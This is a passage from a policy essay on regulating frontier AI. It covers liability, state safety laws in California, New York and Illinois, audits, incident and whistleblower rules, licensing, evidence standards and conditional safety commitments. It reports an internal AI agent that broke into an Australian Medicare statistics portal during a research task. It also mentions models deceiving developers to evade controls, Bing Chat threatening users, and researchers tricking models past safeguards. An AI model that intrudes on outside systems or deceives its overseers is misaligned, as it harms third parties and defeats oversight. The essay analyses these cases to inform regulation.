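In the last row, the developer is too poor to be deterred, which Shavell's survey of accident law calls the judgment-proof problem. A legislature can reduce it by requiring developers to carry insurance, and officials don't need to know anything about AI to do this. But the insurer then has to estimate the risk, and it has little evidence for a catastrophe that has never happened.

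Proving causation may be harder. Suppose criminals use two AI models, a search engine and their own skills to write malicious software that shuts down a hospital. The hospital would have to show that one of the models made a real difference. The best evidence would be records of what the model did, but the developer holds them. A legislature could tell courts to presume that the model contributed if the developer has failed to keep proper records. This would give developers a strong reason to keep records, but it would not help with models that people download and run on their own computers, because the developer would have no records to keep.

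### Management-based regulation

A regulator that wants to prevent harm can also leave most technical decisions to the company. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) studies rules that make companies plan for a public goal but let them choose how to reach it. Its case studies come from food safety, industrial safety and environmental protection.

A technology-based rule would require a sausage factory to install a particular oven, and a performance-based rule would limit the bacteria in its sausages. A management-based rule would require the factory to work out where its meat could become contaminated, decide how to prevent this at each point, and keep records showing that it had done so. Management-based rules suit industries in which companies differ too much for one technical requirement to work for all of them and officials can't easily measure the result. Both conditions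 apply fairly well to frontier AI.

Coglianese and Lazer conclude that this approach makes the relationship between regulators and companies far more complex than other regulation does, because officials have to intervene at several stages of production and "good management" is ambiguous. An official reading the sausage factory's plan has to know enough about bacteria to notice that it leaves out the slicing machine.

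California, New York and Illinois have all taken this approach to frontier AI. California's SB 53 became law in September 2025. AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature* describes it as the weaker sequel to SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. After the veto, Newsom convened experts who recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection as near-term priorities. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* lists all three among the law's main provisions. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois' SB 315 takes effect the same day, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), although some of its main duties don't begin until 2028.

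Each state requires large developers to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), the framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, including how it decides whether a model could be dangerous, protects unreleased models from theft, and manages risks from models that it uses only in-house. The RAISE amendment (New York State Senate, 2026) lists the same subjects but requires a description "in detail".

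Legislators could pass these laws without knowing which capabilities are dangerous or how to test for them. According to the New York text, the major developers had already written such frameworks voluntarily, so the main change is that a company can now be penalized for breaking its own promises. In Illinois the maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the state's attorney general can sue under the Act, but victims keep any rights they have under other laws.

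The penalties are very small for companies of this size. Even if a $1 million fine were certain, it would not deter a developer that could gain more by skipping a promised test. New York cut its maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Keeping the higher figures would have required no technical research.

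### Rules for companies instead of models

All three states reserve their heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. An accountant can check a developer's revenue, and the threshold doesn't become obsolete when training gets more efficient. New York and Illinois count the revenue of affiliated companies too, so a developer can't avoid these duties by moving its models into a small subsidiary.

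Duties on a company can also cover models it never sells. New York and Illinois require large developers to send officials summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, normally every three months. California requires summaries too, according to the legislative digest in Sidley's copy of SB 53. A rule that applied only when a company released a model would not cover these risks.

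But these laws still depend partly on compute. A company counts as a frontier developer only if it has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 FLOP, and its framework has to cover only models above that threshold. A distilled model that took a hundredth of the compute would probably not be covered, even if a large developer made it. The revenue test also misses a start-up that has raised billions of dollars but sold nothing. A legislature could fix both problems without new science, by covering all of a large developer's models and counting investment as well as revenue.

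Illinois also requires registration. From January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state until it has filed a statement of its identity, owners and contacts, and paid its share of the cost of administering the law. A clerk can check whether the statement has arrived. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is again very little for a company with revenue above $500 million.

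### What an auditor in Illinois would check

Illinois is the only one of the three states to require independent audits (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). From 1 January 2028, large developers must hire an outside auditor every year. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as part of a shift from requiring companies to document how they manage risk to requiring them to show that their processes work as intended.

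The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with section 10 of the Act, which covers frameworks, transparency reports and false statements. Much of this work is comparing documents to see whether the framework covers all ten subjects, whether the developer ran the tests it promised, and whether the right people reviewed the results before the model's release. The audit report must also assess the developer's internal controls, including whether it has given senior staff the power to carry out the framework.

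The Act lets each developer define its own thresholds, so it does not limit how dangerous a model may be. Suppose one company promises extra safeguards for any model that at least doubles an amateur's chance of making a pathogen, and another promises them only for a model that multiplies the chance by at least ten. Both then release models that triple it, without extra safeguards. The first company has broken its framework and may have to pay a penalty, while the second passes its audit. Developers therefore have a reason to promise little and to word their promises vaguely. They must publish a justification when they materially change a framework, but the Act sets no standard for that justification.

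SB 315 requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In finance, auditing standards set out how auditors should gather evidence and remain independent, while separate accounting standards set out how companies should prepare their accounts. Frontier AI has no agreed equivalent of those accounting standards. An auditor would need common tests and thresholds to compare one developer's safety with another's. SB 315 doesn't provide these, and creating them is technical work.

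An auditor could still find a good deal without detailed technical knowledge. They don't need to understand pathogens, for example, to notice that a company released a model before finishing its risk assessment. The Act entitles auditors to all the materials they reasonably need, including unredacted documents, though the developer can make them read these on its premises and restrict their notes. The Act doesn't require auditors to test a model themselves. The audit also doesn't directly cover the duty to report incidents, which is in a different section of the Act.

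The developer chooses and pays its own auditor. Neither can have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. But an auditor who wants to be hired again next year may still hesitate to write a harsh report. The public will see a redacted copy of the report.

### Disclosure and incident reports

Officials need very little technical knowledge to enforce disclosure rules, since they can at least notice when a document is missing. In New York and Illinois, a developer that releases a frontier model must publish a report covering details such as the model's languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement.

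In such a report, a company could truthfully write that it had assessed the model under its framework and found the risk acceptable, without giving any detail that an outsider could check. Both states forbid materially false or misleading statements, except reasonable ones made in good faith, and both let companies redact trade secrets. To recognise a weak summary, a reader has to know what tests a careful developer would have run.

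An incident report is harder to leave empty because it concerns a particular event. Illinois requires the date, a short description and the reasons the event qualifies as a "critical safety incident". *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by Pozza, Scott and White, notes that developers have 72 hours to report an incident in New York and 15 days in California. Illinois also allows 72 hours. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, New York and Illinois allow only 24 hours.

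New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in the same way. It can be:

- unauthorised access to a model's parameters that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has become real, where a catastrophic risk is one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
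- a model's use of deception to get around its own developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

### The breach of the Medicare portal

An AI agent breached an Australian government website in 2026, and the case shows what a reporting duty could and could not have achieved. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in Australia's parliament.

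OpenAI had assigned an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute. It then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Without an account or password, it got the server to carry out its instructions, read parts of internal program files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

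OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for cybersecurity tips from the public. Staff saw the message almost 36 hours later and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI's delay and said investigators would also examine why the government's systems had missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

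The table shows when Australia would have heard about the breach under different rules, assuming the incident qualified for reporting, the report went to Australia, and OpenAI learned of the breach on 12 August.

| Situation | Latest date of notice | Days after the breach |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | 10 September | 83 |
| A 15-day duty | 27 August | 69 |
| A 72-hour duty | 15 August | 57 |
| A 72-hour duty, with monitoring that detects the breach on the same day | 22 June | 3 |

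A duty to report within 72 hours would have brought the warning forward by 26 days. That would have been worthwhile, because anyone else who found the flaw could have used it until Services Australia fixed it. But OpenAI took 54 days to document the breach, and a reporting duty has no effect until the company knows it has something to report.

The current state laws would probably not have helped even with the 26 days. Nobody died or was injured, and reading files on a statistics portal is far from a catastrophe. The definition's last category covers deceiving the model's own developer, but the agent broke into someone else's system. As with New York City's hiring law, the company is also the first to judge whether the law applies.

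Even if the incident had qualified, OpenAI would have reported it to officials in the United States. Illinois' Act lets officials pass a report to the state legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies. It doesn't mention foreign governments or the owner of the affected system. New York's office may pass reports to "other governmental entities". That phrase might include Australia's government, but it would not require anyone to tell that government.

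Legislators could solve these problems by redrafting the law so that it requires developers to report any unauthorised access by their agents to an outside computer system, and to notify the system's owner directly. Governments could publish a staffed emergency contact for such warnings, so that they don't wait in a general public inbox. Australia's government, which may introduce AI safety legislation in 2027, could do all of this without any advance in AI research.

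Shortening the 54 days would take better monitoring. A legislature could order developers to review their agents' activity within a day, but staff cannot read billions of records, so developers would need software to flag the suspicious ones. That software would have to be far more accurate than the classifiers for computing jobs, because even one wrong flag in 10,000 runs would mean 100,000 false alarms per billion runs. Without a duty to review this activity, a strict reporting deadline could even backfire, since a company could avoid having to report incidents by not searching its records.

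Some useful precautions are much older than AI agents. OpenAI could have limited the agent to a list of approved websites, though the agent would then have been less useful for research. Services Australia could have found the flaw by testing its own portal, or perhaps noticed the strange requests to its server.

Liability would have added little pressure in this case. OpenAI can pay and has admitted that its agent was responsible, but the harm seems to have been small. Australia might never have identified the intruder if OpenAI had kept quiet, so a company that expected a large claim would have had a reason to stay silent.

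### Whistleblowers

Whistleblower laws make it safer for employees to tell officials about problems that no outside instrument would reveal. By 12 August, for instance, some of OpenAI's staff knew about the Medicare breach, but the Australian government did not. These laws don't require officials to know beforehand what to look for.

SB 315 bars developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a violation of the Act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, update the employee who made the report every month on the investigation, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. A director who is the subject of a complaint doesn't receive it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, these protections go beyond California's, while New York's law has no whistleblower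 provisions.

Such a law would probably have given little help to an OpenAI employee who wanted to warn Australia. The breach posed no obvious catastrophic risk. The Act protects disclosures to the state agency, the attorney general, federal authorities and some people within the company, but it doesn't mention foreign governments. It also covers only employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer in another team who found a problem would have to rely on Illinois' general whistleblower law.

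Legislators could extend the protection to all employees and to reports made to more recipients. But employees can report only what they know, and there is no sign that anyone at OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach before its review. Officials also need enough expertise to tell a serious report from a mistaken one, especially if the company sends a team of engineers to dispute a former employee's account.

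### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. It is one page long, according to *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (Crowell & Moring, 2026).

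Under the Accord, each company monitors its models during training and deployment, and an internal team makes sure that the monitoring works. An independent external auditor or evaluator also checks this, and an independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that someone fixes the problems. This is management-based regulation, except that no official checks the companies' plans and a company that breaks its commitments faces no penalty.

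The Accord addresses the Medicare case better than the state laws do in one respect, because it covers small breaches as well as catastrophes. The companies promise to ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). However, none of the four commitments requires a company to tell the victim or a government when it fails to prevent a breach.

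The auditors face the same difficulty as those in Illinois. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord does not establish a common auditor or specify a single testing method. The companies will meet regularly to agree on standards and best practices. They have the necessary knowledge, but they would be writing the standards for their own audits.

The Accord may still make later laws easier to pass, because companies that already have auditors and board committees will find it harder to call those laws unworkable. It accepts that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Illinois lets developers follow an equivalent federal law, regulation or guidance document instead of its own Act, but only if it requires independent audits. A voluntary accord would probably not qualify.

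### Bans

Regulators can enforce some bans without measuring how well a system works. The EU's AI Act, for example, forbids employers to use AI to infer their workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. An inspector who finds such a system in an office may be able to tell what it does from the product's brochure, and needn't determine its error rate or weigh its benefits.

Some cases still raise technical questions. The EU doesn't count tiredness as an emotion, so an employer may use a camera to detect when a lorry driver is falling asleep. An inspector might then have to check whether the same software also scores the driver's mood. A company can also hide a forbidden use, although its employees are likely to know if software is analysing their faces every day.

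Bans on dangerous capabilities are much harder to apply than bans on particular uses. According to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*, the 2025 version of New York's RAISE Act would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that they determined would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning 100 serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Because the developer would have made that judgment, the regulator could have started without its own test. But a developer that wanted to release a model would have had an incentive to judge the risk reasonable, and the state would have needed its own evidence of what the model could do to prove the developer wrong. The section headings in the final law include no such ban.

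A ban on all training runs above a certain size would avoid that problem, but it would also stop harmless work, and the regulator would still have to find secret training runs.

### Licences and the burden of proof

The three state laws let a developer release a model without first convincing anyone that it is safe. A licensing system would require the developer to convince a regulator first, as drug companies must before they sell a medicine. If the evidence were unclear, the model would stay off the market. The regulator would not have to prove that a model was dangerous, and the developer, which has the model and the engineers, would have to pay for the research.

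But someone must decide what counts as proof. Suppose the regulator wants to be 95% sure that an AI agent breaks into other people's systems in fewer than a share *r* of its tasks. If the agent passes *n* independent tests without doing so, the developer has shown this once (1 − *r*)^*n* is no more than 5%, which requires about

*n* = 3 ÷ *r*

tests. The number becomes very large for agents that carry out a great many tasks:

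| Failure rate to rule out | Tests needed without a single failure | Break-ins at that rate in 1 billion tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 10 |

A company that can review billions of runs could perhaps manage 300 million tests. But it would need software that reliably recognised a break-in, and the Medicare breach went undocumented for nearly two months. The tests would also have to resemble real tasks closely enough that the agent behaved the same way in both. The licensing system would amount to a ban if the regulator insisted on tests that nobody knew how to run, but if it accepted easier ones, the developer could meet its burden of proof without showing much about safety.

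A regulator could begin with licence conditions it already knows how to check, such as insurance, complete records of what agents do, a cybersecurity inspection, and a named manager who must warn outsiders of a breach. These conditions would make it easier to hold a developer responsible after something goes wrong, but meeting them would be weak evidence that its model was safe. Customers who took the licence as a sign of safety might trust the model more than they should.

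## Should lawmakers act before the evidence is in?

A legislature that wants to regulate frontier models has to judge harms that mostly haven't happened yet. If it acts too early, it may pass a useless or harmful rule that is hard to remove, but if it waits for conclusive proof, the harm may come first. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "evidence dilemma". More than 100 experts contributed to the report, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations. It does not recommend a policy.

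The dilemma arises because AI changes faster than researchers can study it. Evidence is also much better for some risks than for others. Bengio and colleagues, for example, find robust evidence on harms from AI-generated media but have to rely on theory, modelling and laboratory studies for dangers that depend on future models.

Lawmakers also know little about which safety measures work. Bengio and colleagues found limited evidence that companies' risk management reduces harm in practice, partly because companies report few incidents. Waiting may not produce more evidence, because nobody can observe the effects of a legal duty until companies have to follow it.

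### The case for a high standard of evidence

In September 2024, during the dispute over California's SB 1047, 17 academics set out a position between strong regulation and none. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora et al., 2024) argues that lawmakers should require strong evidence of a risk before they adopt "highly committal" policy, because a major law might otherwise do more harm than good.

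They wanted researchers to measure marginal risk, the danger that AI adds beyond that of existing technology. If 10% of amateurs can complete a dangerous laboratory task with a search engine and 12% can with an AI model, the marginal risk is the extra two percentage points. They also proposed a blueprint that would match possible events, such as a model gaining a certain ability, to policy responses. They favoured more transparency but largely left the details, such as what developers should report and to whom, for further study.

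The same 17 academics and three others published a more specific proposal in July 2025. It recommends that governments:

- encourage developers and outside experts to test models before release, and to publish the conditions of the tests, such as who paid for them
- require major AI companies to disclose more about their safety practices, to the public as well as to officials
- collect reports of harm after release, as the United States does for cyberattacks
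- protect outside researchers who test models in good faith
- strengthen defences that would be useful even without AI, such as the security of ordinary software
- help scientists to establish where they agree.

Legal protection for researchers would remove an obstacle to testing whether criminals could misuse a model. These tests often involve tricking the model into ignoring its safeguards. Many developers' terms of service forbid this, so researchers risk losing access or being sued. Under the proposal, researchers who followed agreed rules and reported faults responsibly would be safe from legal action. A legislature could grant this protection without first deciding how dangerous any model is.

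### The reply by Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell criticised the first version in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (February 2025), before the second appeared. They value evidence, but think that setting a high standard for it favours inaction, because the evidence that reaches lawmakers is biased.

Companies disclose selectively. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the technical and management decisions behind it, so other researchers could not learn from them. Some harms are also harder to measure than others. A researcher can easily check whether a model insults a group of people, but models trained not to insult the group still describe it with subtler bias.

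Past safety is a poor guide to rare disasters. Casper and colleagues point out that the space shuttle Challenger completed nine missions before it exploded in 1986. Even if each flight had carried a 5% risk of disaster, the chance of nine successes in a row would have been 63% (0.95^9).

Casper and colleagues compare recent demands for more evidence about AI with a doctor's testimony on tobacco in 1965 and a paper against climate action from 1990. The wording is strikingly similar. But people ask for more evidence when it really is thin, as well as when they want to delay, so the similarity is weak evidence that AI is dangerous. Casper and colleagues also object that one paper calling for more evidence had 17 authors, five of whom had undisclosed ties to companies that AI regulation might affect, including Meta. The 2025 version of that paper lists such ties, cites Casper and colleagues,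 and warns that the tobacco industry used inconclusive studies to hold back regulation.

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with AI, from process rules, which govern how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that limited scientific understanding can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to adopt a process rule, because the rule will produce some of the missing information.

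They list 15 goals for such rules, including model registration, independent risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection. By their count, in February 2025 the EU had fully adopted nine of the 15 and the United States only one, a government AI safety institute. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws covering several of the others.

They found no progress anywhere on the goal of letting courts compare a developer's safety records with those of its competitors, which could help a court judge whether the developer was negligent. This would require a duty to keep records. Lawyers often advise companies not to write down dangers, since a victim could use the document in court. If the law requires every developer to keep such records, a company can't protect itself by not keeping them.

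Casper and colleagues say process rules place little burden on developers, and that the leading developers had already promised to do the most demanding things on the paper's list. They expect a badly placed registration threshold to cause, at worst, unnecessary paperwork for some companies. This is convincing for registration but less so for independent risk assessments. If only a few organisations can assess a frontier model, a developer may have to delay a release until one is free, and the rule works like a temporary ban. A process rule can also produce very little evidence, for example when a company publishes a safety report too vague for anyone to check.

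### How much the two proposals share

| Subject | The 2025 proposal | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Tests before release | Encourage developers to test and to work with outsiders | Require internal and independent assessments |
| Disclosure | Require more from major companies, especially to the public | Require more, with an unredacted version for officials |
| Harm after release | Collect reports of harm | Require incident reports and regular monitoring reports |
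| Outside researchers | Protect good-faith research from legal action | Make developers document any protection they offer |
| Compute thresholds | Don't rely on them absolutely | Acceptable for process rules, despite their faults |

The two groups would give a legislature similar advice about what to do first. The main difference is that Casper and colleagues more often want the law to require what the 2025 proposal would encourage. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, of which Bommasani was a lead author, brings the two positions even closer by counting well-founded predictions as evidence, alongside harm that has already happened.

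Agreement on this point now extends well beyond the two groups. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which summarises what AI researchers around the world agree on, concludes that governments can greatly help research by setting up reporting systems that generate evidence. Bengio and colleagues write that China, the EU and the United States have begun to introduce such measures.

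Neither group says how much evidence a legislature needs before it imposes a costly limit, such as a ban on releasing a model. Bommasani and colleagues ask for a high standard without defining it. Casper and colleagues mostly leave substantive rules for later. A government that adopted every reporting requirement from both lists would still have to decide what to do if the reports were alarming but inconclusive.

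### Deciding the response in advance

One answer is to agree on the response before the evidence arrives. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024), an essay for the Carnegie Endowment, a US research institute, describes how this could work. A company or government promises to have certain protections in place if a model has a certain capability, and to delay the model if they aren't ready. Karnofsky presents this as a way to prepare for risks that today's models don't yet pose without slowing development unnecessarily.

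Conditional commitments let people who disagree about the future agree on a policy. Suppose a safeguard costs $200 million, and the law will require it only if a model becomes able to guide an amateur through making a pathogen. A legislator who sees a 10% chance of this puts the law's expected cost at $20 million. A colleague who sees a 90% chance puts it at $180 million but thinks the protection is worth far more. Both can vote for the law, though the sceptic would have opposed requiring the safeguard immediately.

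The newsletter Transformer noticed that Bommasani and colleagues' blueprint closely resembles these commitments. The 2025 proposal makes the connection itself and notes that governments already use if-then plans in fiscal and disaster policy. A government planning for floods can measure a river's height, but for AI the trigger depends on tests that can give different results for the same model.

A different worry is that people may not act even when the evidence arrives. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a forum post, imagines a commitment made in 2020 to pause AI development if a model appeared to behave deceptively or pretended to share its developers' aims. The post argues that models have since done this or come close, but nobody has paused. This is weak evidence, because the author chose the trigger after knowing the results and nobody had made the promise. Companies began making real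 promises of this kind in 2023.

### What companies did with their commitments

Anthropic published the first such company policy in September 2023. It defined levels of capability, each requiring stricter safeguards than the last, and committed Anthropic to pause if a model reached a level before the safeguards were ready. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that 11 other companies later adopted similar frameworks. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025, but find that the frameworks differ in which risks they cover, how they define thresholds and what happens when a model reaches one.

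Some of the promises worked. In May 2025 Anthropic activated its third level of safeguards, which includes stronger protection against theft and software that blocks help with biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic (2026) says it developed better blocking software because it had to meet its own policy. This is a company's account of its own success, but other companies took similar precautions. According to Bengio and colleagues, several developers released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make weapons.

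Inconclusive evidence was therefore enough to trigger a response when the response was not too burdensome. It was much less useful for persuading others to act. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would help convince governments and competitors of the danger. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, but this only made it hard to argue that the risk was low. It did not prove that the risk was high. Anthropic then supported a long laboratory trial, which gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

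On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the commitment to pause. It now promises to keep its existing safeguards whatever its competitors do. Many stronger measures, such as security good enough to stop a state from stealing a model, are now recommendations for the whole industry. Williams and Freund, writing for the Centre for the Governance of AI, explain that Anthropic will adopt stronger measures only if other companies do or if it has a clear lead.

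Anthropic's main reason was that pausing alone would let less careful companies take the lead. Williams and Freund also report that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because that could require very expensive safeguards or a pause. A conditional commitment can therefore distort the evidence it depends on if the company that pays for the response also decides whether the threshold has been reached.

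The old promise was weaker than many people thought. From its second version, the policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, acknowledges in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that readers could easily get the impression that the commitment was binding, although Anthropic had always been able to revise it. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more versions between April and July.

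Anthropic has replaced the pause commitment with published, non-binding safety goals and a report on its models' risks every three to six months. The reports also cover models it uses only in-house, if it decides they pose significant extra risk. Williams and Freund at first disliked the rewrite but came to see it more favourably, because they doubted Anthropic would ever have paused and preferred an honest policy to a promise it would not keep. They still worry that other companies will weaken their commitments without publishing more in return, and that Anthropic will largely be assessing its own work.

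A law could solve some of these problems. It would bind every competitor in the country, no company could rewrite it, and an official could decide whether a model had reached the threshold. The law would still need a measurable trigger. A legislature could require safeguards whenever a developer can't rule out a dangerous capability, much as companies did in 2025. This would protect the public while the evidence is unclear, but some developers would pay for safeguards their models don't need, so the trigger becomes harder to justify as the safeguards get more expensive.

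### A worked example

Before deciding whether to wait, a legislature would have to estimate amounts like the ones in this example. Suppose an imperfect rule is ready now and would prevent $5 billion more in harm each year than it costs. A better rule, with a net gain of $9 billion a year, will be ready in two years. Acting now would gain $10 billion over those two years.

The danger is that the imperfect rule blocks the better one. Legislators may feel that they have dealt with the problem, and companies that have paid to comply may oppose any change. If the better rule would have lasted ten years, the country loses $4 billion in each of them, or $40 billion. With *b* as the chance of blocking, acting now pays on average when

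10 > 40 × *b*,

which means when *b* is below 25%. The answer changes a good deal with the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Acting now pays if the chance of blocking is below |
|---|---|
| None | 25% |
| The early rule gains $4 billion a year instead of $5 billion | 16% |
| The early rule produces evidence that brings the better rule forward by a year, unless it blocks it | 32% |
| If waiting, there is a 10% chance that no rule ever passes | 48% |
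| An early rule that blocks the better one expires after five of the ten years, and the better rule replaces it | 50% |
| The same rule expires, but nothing replaces it | 15% |

The third row reflects Casper and colleagues' argument that a rule that generates evidence is worth more than its direct benefits. The fourth shows that the basic example overstates the case for waiting, because it assumes the better rule is certain to pass if lawmakers wait. An expiry date can help a great deal, but only if the legislature later agrees on a replacement.

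Each figure stands for a real quantity that nobody knows well. The yearly gain depends on how much harm a rule prevents. If a rule costs $1 billion a year to follow and removes a 1% yearly chance of a $600 billion disaster, the net gain is $5 billion a year. If it removes only a 0.1% chance, the net loss is $400 million a year. Researchers can't currently tell these two cases apart for a disaster that has never happened. They can estimate the cost of compliance much more accurately, so a rule's costs may seem more certain than its benefits.

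The two-year wait stands for the time needed to develop better tests and turn them into law. It could be much longer, because each new model may require new studies. A longer wait makes an early rule more valuable. If the better rule took four years to arrive and still lasted ten, the early rule would gain $20 billion, and acting early would be worthwhile as long as the chance of blocking the better rule was no more than 50%. The $40 billion loss depends on the quality of a future rule that nobody has written yet.

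The chance that an early law will block a later one is probably the hardest figure to estimate. The Montreal Protocol's first limits on CFCs did not block the later phase-out. The 1963 test ban may have delayed a comprehensive treaty by reducing the fallout that had alarmed the public, though other disputes also delayed it. A few cases like these can't show whether the chance for an AI law is 10% or 40%, and in the basic example that difference determines whether lawmakers should act.

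Lawmakers can write a rule that is easy to update, as the Montreal Protocol is. They could let a regulator replace an outdated test and require it to publish a decision every year on whether to do so. Reporting duties are easier to replace than a licensing system that companies have spent years building their business around. But a legislature that passes only a reporting law may find it harder to win support for a second AI law, and the reports would then produce evidence that nobody acts on.

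## Who supplies the expertise, and what are the risks of relying on them?

A government that makes AI companies report on safety needs people who can tell a good report from a bad one. Most of those people work for the companies, or for small organisations that can examine a model closely only if its developer lets them. Governments could hire more experts without waiting for new research, but they also have to decide whose experts to trust.

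### What regulators need experts for

In their 2024 position paper, Reuel and colleagues call for experts at every stage of policy, from setting priorities to enforcement. Central banks rely on economists' data to set interest rates, and an AI regulator similarly needs people who can follow how fast models are improving. Expertise in enforcement also deters violations, because a company has more reason to obey the rules if it knows officials will understand its records.

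US rules on chip exports show how a requirement can fail for lack of expertise. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of chips above a performance threshold. Within months, according to 80,000 Hours' career guide *Technical governance*, Nvidia had a new chip for Chinese customers, with the same underlying design and one specification changed just enough to escape the rule. An engineer who knew how chipmakers adjust their products could have warned the officials without any new research, though they might not have listened.

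The guide also claims that many such jobs require less technical knowledge than people assume, and that even a bachelor's degree in computer science is often highly valued in Washington. 80,000 Hours wants its readers to apply for these jobs, so it has a reason to make them sound accessible. But the claim fits the chip case, where officials needed working knowledge of an industry more than research experience.

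The Boeing 737 MAX is a more serious case. Boeing gave the aircraft software called MCAS, which could push the nose down automatically. In 2018 and 2019, faulty sensor readings caused it to do so on two flights, and the crashes killed 346 people. Engineers at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had underestimated the software's risks, but known methods of safety analysis could have shown them the danger of letting it act on a single sensor.

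But better-trained officials might not have been enough. The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees. Boeing made MCAS more powerful during development, and in a 2021 settlement with US prosecutors it admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about the software. An expert official would have asked harder questions but would still have needed a way to check Boeing's answers.

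### How many experts governments have

Reuel and colleagues cite figures showing that less than 1% of new AI PhDs in the United States took government jobs, while over 65% went to the private sector and more than 25% to universities. These figures come from a 2017 publication, which predates ChatGPT and the first government institutes for testing AI, so they are weak evidence of where graduates go now. Pay is probably still an obstacle to government hiring, since AI companies pay technical staff much more than governments do and the gap widens with seniority.

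The UK has gone furthest in hiring its own experts. In 2025 its AI Security Institute reported a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. Its American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), started with far less money. Congress allowed it up to $10 million in 2024. The EU's AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but some of their work is unrelated to testing, and its evaluation unit had only 36 staff in 2026.

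Companies can outspend these institutes. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. That averages at least $200 million a year each, roughly twice the British institute's 2025 budget.

Governments also differ in what they can make a company do. The British institute has many skilled testers but no legal right to examine a model before its release. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes the company's agreements with both institutes as voluntary. The European Commission has the legal power to evaluate models but a much smaller team. The UK could pass a law and the EU could hire more people, and neither step depends on research.

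Some governments have bought expertise instead. In early 2025 the US institute chose Scale AI, a company that supplies AI developers with training data, as its first outside evaluator. Scale AI's *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI* argued that without such help governments would have to build their own testing infrastructure, which would be "costly and time-consuming". A few months later Meta, which develops frontier models, bought 49% of Scale AI. The purchase may not have affected any test results, but a government that can't repeat its contractor's tests would have trouble finding out whether it did.

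### Industry's influence on standards

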